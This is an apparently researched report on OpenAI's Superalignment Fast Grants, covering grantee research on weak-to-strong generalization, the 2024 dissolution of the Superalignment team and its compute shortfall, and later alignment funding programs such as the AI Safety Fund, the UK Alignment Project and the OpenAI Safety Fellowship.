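EleutherAI received $250,000. In 2024, its interpretability team published *Weak to Strong*, a post on weak-to-strong generalization, the research direction OpenAI most wanted to fund. The team repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one. The post does not credit the program, so its connection to the grant is inferred from the recipient and the subject.

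The larger model did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement, so the basic effect held up. This was a useful check because Burns and colleagues had used OpenAI's own models, which outsiders could not train in the same way.

The team then tried to strengthen the effect and mostly failed. In one attempt, they had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the improved labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. They also used simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to find labels that looked wrong. Dropping those labels, or replacing them with the classifiers' predictions, generally gave worse results than leaving the data unchanged.

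The confidence term, which had worked well for OpenAI's largest models, came closest to helping. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the benefit was not clear in statistical tests that account for the size of the differences (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this scale. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the larger model's knowledge of these tasks. It also pointed out that even when a model generalizes well, people still have to verify this with a more reliable source of correct answers than unaided human judgment.

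Two EleutherAI researchers, Mallen and Belrose (2024), then asked how much such answers are worth in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They supposed that a developer can buy some good labels at a higher price, rather than having only weak ones. This work also matches the grant in subject and date, though its funding is unconfirmed.

In their main experiment, a good label cost one unit and a weak label a tenth of a unit. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on weak labels first and then on good ones, and varied how they divided the budget. Buying only weak labels worked best with 64 units or less, and buying only good ones worked best with 1,024 or more. At budgets of 256 and 512 units, a mixture did better than either alone. The weak labels produced most of the improvement, after which good labels added more per unit spent.

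The results also depended on what the model already knew. At a budget of 65 units, adding two worked examples to each training prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, even though the examples themselves had weak labels. In a separate test on exam-style questions, a few hundred good labels were enough to draw out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model.

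If that trend continues, supervising a very capable model may take only a few trustworthy labels. However, Mallen and Belrose already had the correct answers to all their questions and could choose what price to assign to a label. For a task that no person can judge, a developer may not be able to buy good labels at all.

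## What happened after the team was dissolved?

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI lost several of the people behind the Fast Grants in the same weeks that it was due to pay the winners. By late May, six of the 18 people it had credited in the announcement were gone, and the Superalignment team no longer existed.

### How the team ended

Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, may have stopped working there before the grants program began. In November 2023, he voted to fire Sam Altman, then said he regretted it when OpenAI's staff rebelled. Altman soon returned as chief executive. People familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that Sutskever never came back to work and did not direct the team after Thanksgiving. According to other reports, he was leading it remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI credited Sutskever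 in the grants announcement three weeks after his involvement ended.

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Hemmadi (2024) relayed the news in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* on 12 April, just as the first grant payments were due. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a planning document on AI safety, shared with outside researchers for feedback.

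Two more of the credited people had left by mid-May, according to the LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*: William Saunders, a researcher, and Chris Clark, OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives. Clark's departure probably mattered more to the grants because the nonprofit was paying for them.

Sutskever and Jan Leike then resigned within hours of each other, Hetzner (2024) reported on 15 May in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. In a friendly parting message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike explained his reasons two days later. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "until we reached a breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of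 models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and set out their own approach to safety. By Kahn's account, this approach put much more weight on testing models under development than on working out how to make future, more powerful ones safe, which was the work the grants were for.

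Some of the research continued. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, seems to have taken over leading the alignment work, and former team members moved to groups where they could pursue similar projects. That summer, McAleese and colleagues published a study of AI code reviewers in which they thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment".

But people also kept leaving. By August, Schulman had left, and so had Collin Burns, the seventh person from the grants announcement to go. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In May, it had set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations about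 all its projects, but the committee's job was oversight rather than research.

### The compute pledge

Half a dozen sources told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the 20% of compute it pledged to the team in 2023. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity in the company, or both. They said the team instead got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers who needed more chips between those reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned the team down.

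The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Five sources said the team's compute shortage worsened after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said it had existed from the beginning. By either account, the team was short of compute during the winter when OpenAI was inviting outsiders to apply for grants.

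In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share of compute at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team therefore received between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised if the percentage refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, or a larger fraction if it refers to the company's growing total. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle the matter.

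### What happened to the grants

OpenAI's nonprofit paid grantees $4.9 million in 2024. OpenAI had to report only the year of each payment, so the tax return does not show whether any payments came after the team was dissolved in May.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) acknowledges support from the Fast Grants and first appeared in March, the month OpenAI had promised decisions. That suggests OpenAI kept to its timetable, unless the researchers added the acknowledgment in a later version. In June, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, the Princeton researchers thanked it for their grant. Neither paper mentions a delay or a cancelled award, but researchers would be unlikely to raise such problems in an acknowledgment.

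OpenAI has not said who ran the program after the team was dissolved, or who replaced Aschenbrenner and Clark. Its nonprofit reported one employee and $14,076 in salaries and benefits for all of 2024, so employees of OpenAI's business presumably handled the administration.

No grantee appears to have said publicly what happened to the Slack group, office hours and quarterly progress emails that OpenAI also offered. The emails were the easiest to continue because they only needed someone to receive them. According to its tax return, the nonprofit may require periodic reports from grantees, depending on the grant, so the reporting did not have to end when the team was dissolved.

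Office hours required researchers with time and an interest in the subject. OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization had twelve authors, and seven of them had left by August 2024. They were the obvious people for grantees in that area to consult, though the remaining staff could still have held office hours. A shared Slack group could also have continued without much help from OpenAI, since outside researchers were to join it too.

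The evidence against a second round is stronger, though still indirect. In September 2025, OpenAI's application page still listed a deadline of 18 February 2024. OpenAI has announced neither a new round nor a second year of the Superalignment Fellowship. The nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, down from $5 million in 2023, so no outside donor gave it money for a second round. OpenAI's business could have paid for one, but an open call for applications would be hard to keep secret.

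### Size, independence and reliance on one team

Most critics in 2024 wrote about the team, and their arguments only partly apply to the grants. In *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, one commenter dismissed OpenAI's big commitments, including Superalignment, as "just safety-washing and virtue signaling". The same charge against the grants would be that $10 million was a cheap way to look serious. OpenAI never put a dollar value on its pledge of a fifth of the compute it had secured, but if that compute was worth $1 billion, the pledge would have been worth $200 million, or 20 times the grant program.

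Another commenter replied that OpenAI contained competing factions, some of which really wanted the research. This commenter argued that a company interested only in publicity would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying, rather than on niche papers that most policymakers never read. The first commenter countered that the safety faction's motives mattered little if another faction could overrule it.

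That criticism is fair for the compute, which OpenAI's leaders could withhold each quarter, but weaker for the grants, because a university that has received its money is not affected by later disputes inside the company. OpenAI is known to have paid about half of the $10 million, which is probably a better record than it has on the compute. The grants were also meant to solve a different problem, the shortage of researchers. But no grant of this size would have let an academic run experiments at the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

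In February 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said the field needs independent teams to test ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". That is a good argument against letting a company choose its outside researchers. The Fast Grants call had largely followed OpenAI's own roadmap, and a researcher hoping for a second grant would have had a reason to stay close to it and to avoid embarrassing the company.

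There was some reason to worry that OpenAI would discourage research that embarrassed it. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on AI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. But grantees did not work for OpenAI, and their terms required them to make their results public. EleutherAI reported that most of its attempts to improve on OpenAI's favorite method had failed, and the Princeton paper criticized standard safety training. Researchers trying to flatter a sponsor would not have published these results, so OpenAI probably influenced the research more by choosing which questions to fund than by shaping the answers.

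A funder with its own agenda can still make a field more independent if the field has few other funders. Yadav made a similar argument in *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. The effective altruism movement has funded much of AI safety, and Yadav urged groups associated with it to apply so that they would rely less on money from their own community.

Reliance on a single team is the most serious of these weaknesses. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to win compute for the others. The grants also depended on a few people, and Aschenbrenner, who took credit for making them happen, was gone within four months. Paying early protected grantees from much of this. It could not protect the parts that needed continuing effort, such as mentoring, later installments and a second year of fellowships, and nothing is known about those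 parts.

### OpenAI's other outside funding

OpenAI had run two smaller programs before the Fast Grants. Democratic Inputs to AI, announced in May 2023, paid ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. The Cybersecurity Grant Program followed in June with $1 million for defensive uses of AI. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) let the company accept or reject proposals at its sole discretion and use the winners' names in promotional material. Researchers kept ownership of the intellectual property in their proposals.

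OpenAI has also contributed to two funds with several backers. The AI Safety Fund, started in late 2023, has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025, and OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million in February 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI began choosing individuals itself again through the OpenAI Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026).

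| Program | Money | Who can apply | Who selects | Other support | Recipients named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | Labs, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students | OpenAI | Slack group and office hours promised | No public list found |
| Democratic Inputs | $1 million | Individuals, teams, organizations | OpenAI | Demonstration day with OpenAI staff | Yes |
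| Cybersecurity grants | $1 million at launch | Adults, subject to US sanctions rules | OpenAI | Credits for using its models | Some |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total; $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 | Recipients include universities, nonprofits and companies | The fund, after reviewing proposals | Not specified | Yes |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total; £5.6 million from OpenAI | Researchers worldwide | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | Optional compute and expert advice | Yes |
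| Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend; amount not in the announcement | Researchers, engineers and practitioners | OpenAI | Mentors, model credits, workspace | Not in the announcement |

Democratic Inputs has ended. OpenAI published its lessons from the ten projects in January 2024 and set up a team to build on them. In March 2025, OpenAI was still widening the range of topics its cybersecurity program would fund.

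The AI Safety Fund survived the loss of its first manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals, and said the remaining money would go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. The fund had its own money and several backers with an interest in its survival, whereas the Fast Grants had no comparable successor to take over. But the companies gained a more direct role in managing the fund, so it became no more independent of them.

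### Letting someone else choose

The Alignment Project goes further in separating funding from the choice of research. OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of projects the fund could support without influencing the selection process. UK AISI already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and OpenAI was supplying about a fifth of the total budget. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the grant.

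Much more is known about how this program chose its winners. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and team ability, then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. They helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects won funding, fewer than one in 13 applications, and UK AISI published the full list.

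The Fast Grants call had presented alignment as a machine learning problem, but the Alignment Project also funds work in economics, cognitive science and mathematics. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Part of it studies what an AI system should remember and forget. OpenAI wanted newcomers, so an economist could have applied for a Fast Grant, but would have had to fit this idea into a call written around language model experiments.

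Other projects are closer to OpenAI's old list. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This resembles scalable oversight, although LawZero also wants to train the checker to have as little agency as possible. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

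In explaining the grant, OpenAI also changed the role it gave outside researchers. In 2023, it had encouraged them to extend its own team's experiments. By 2026, it was saying that companies like itself were best placed to do research that needed the most advanced models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers should explore theory and ideas that would still matter if today's methods failed. This division of labor makes outside researchers less dependent on OpenAI, but leaves fewer of them able to check the company's work on its own models.

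Sixty awards from a government body are also less vulnerable to a reorganization at OpenAI, though governments can change their priorities too. UK AISI planned to open applications for another round in summer 2026.

The Safety Fellowship is closer to the original program. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so its first group should now be a little over halfway through. OpenAI offers fellows a mentor and a place to work in Berkeley, and expects them to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset, by the end. Unlike the Superalignment Fellowship, it is not limited to graduate students, and it lasts less than five months instead of a year. Its priorities include privacy, serious misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and they apply to both existing and future systems.

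The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the New Yorker published its investigation. By then, OpenAI had also closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, and its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. The article questioned whether an outside fellowship could substitute for research inside the company.

The timing proves little, because a program with mentors, office space and an application process takes more than a few hours to arrange. The concern about substitution is harder to answer, because fellows receive credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI itself justifies doing alignment research in-house by saying that some of it requires that access.
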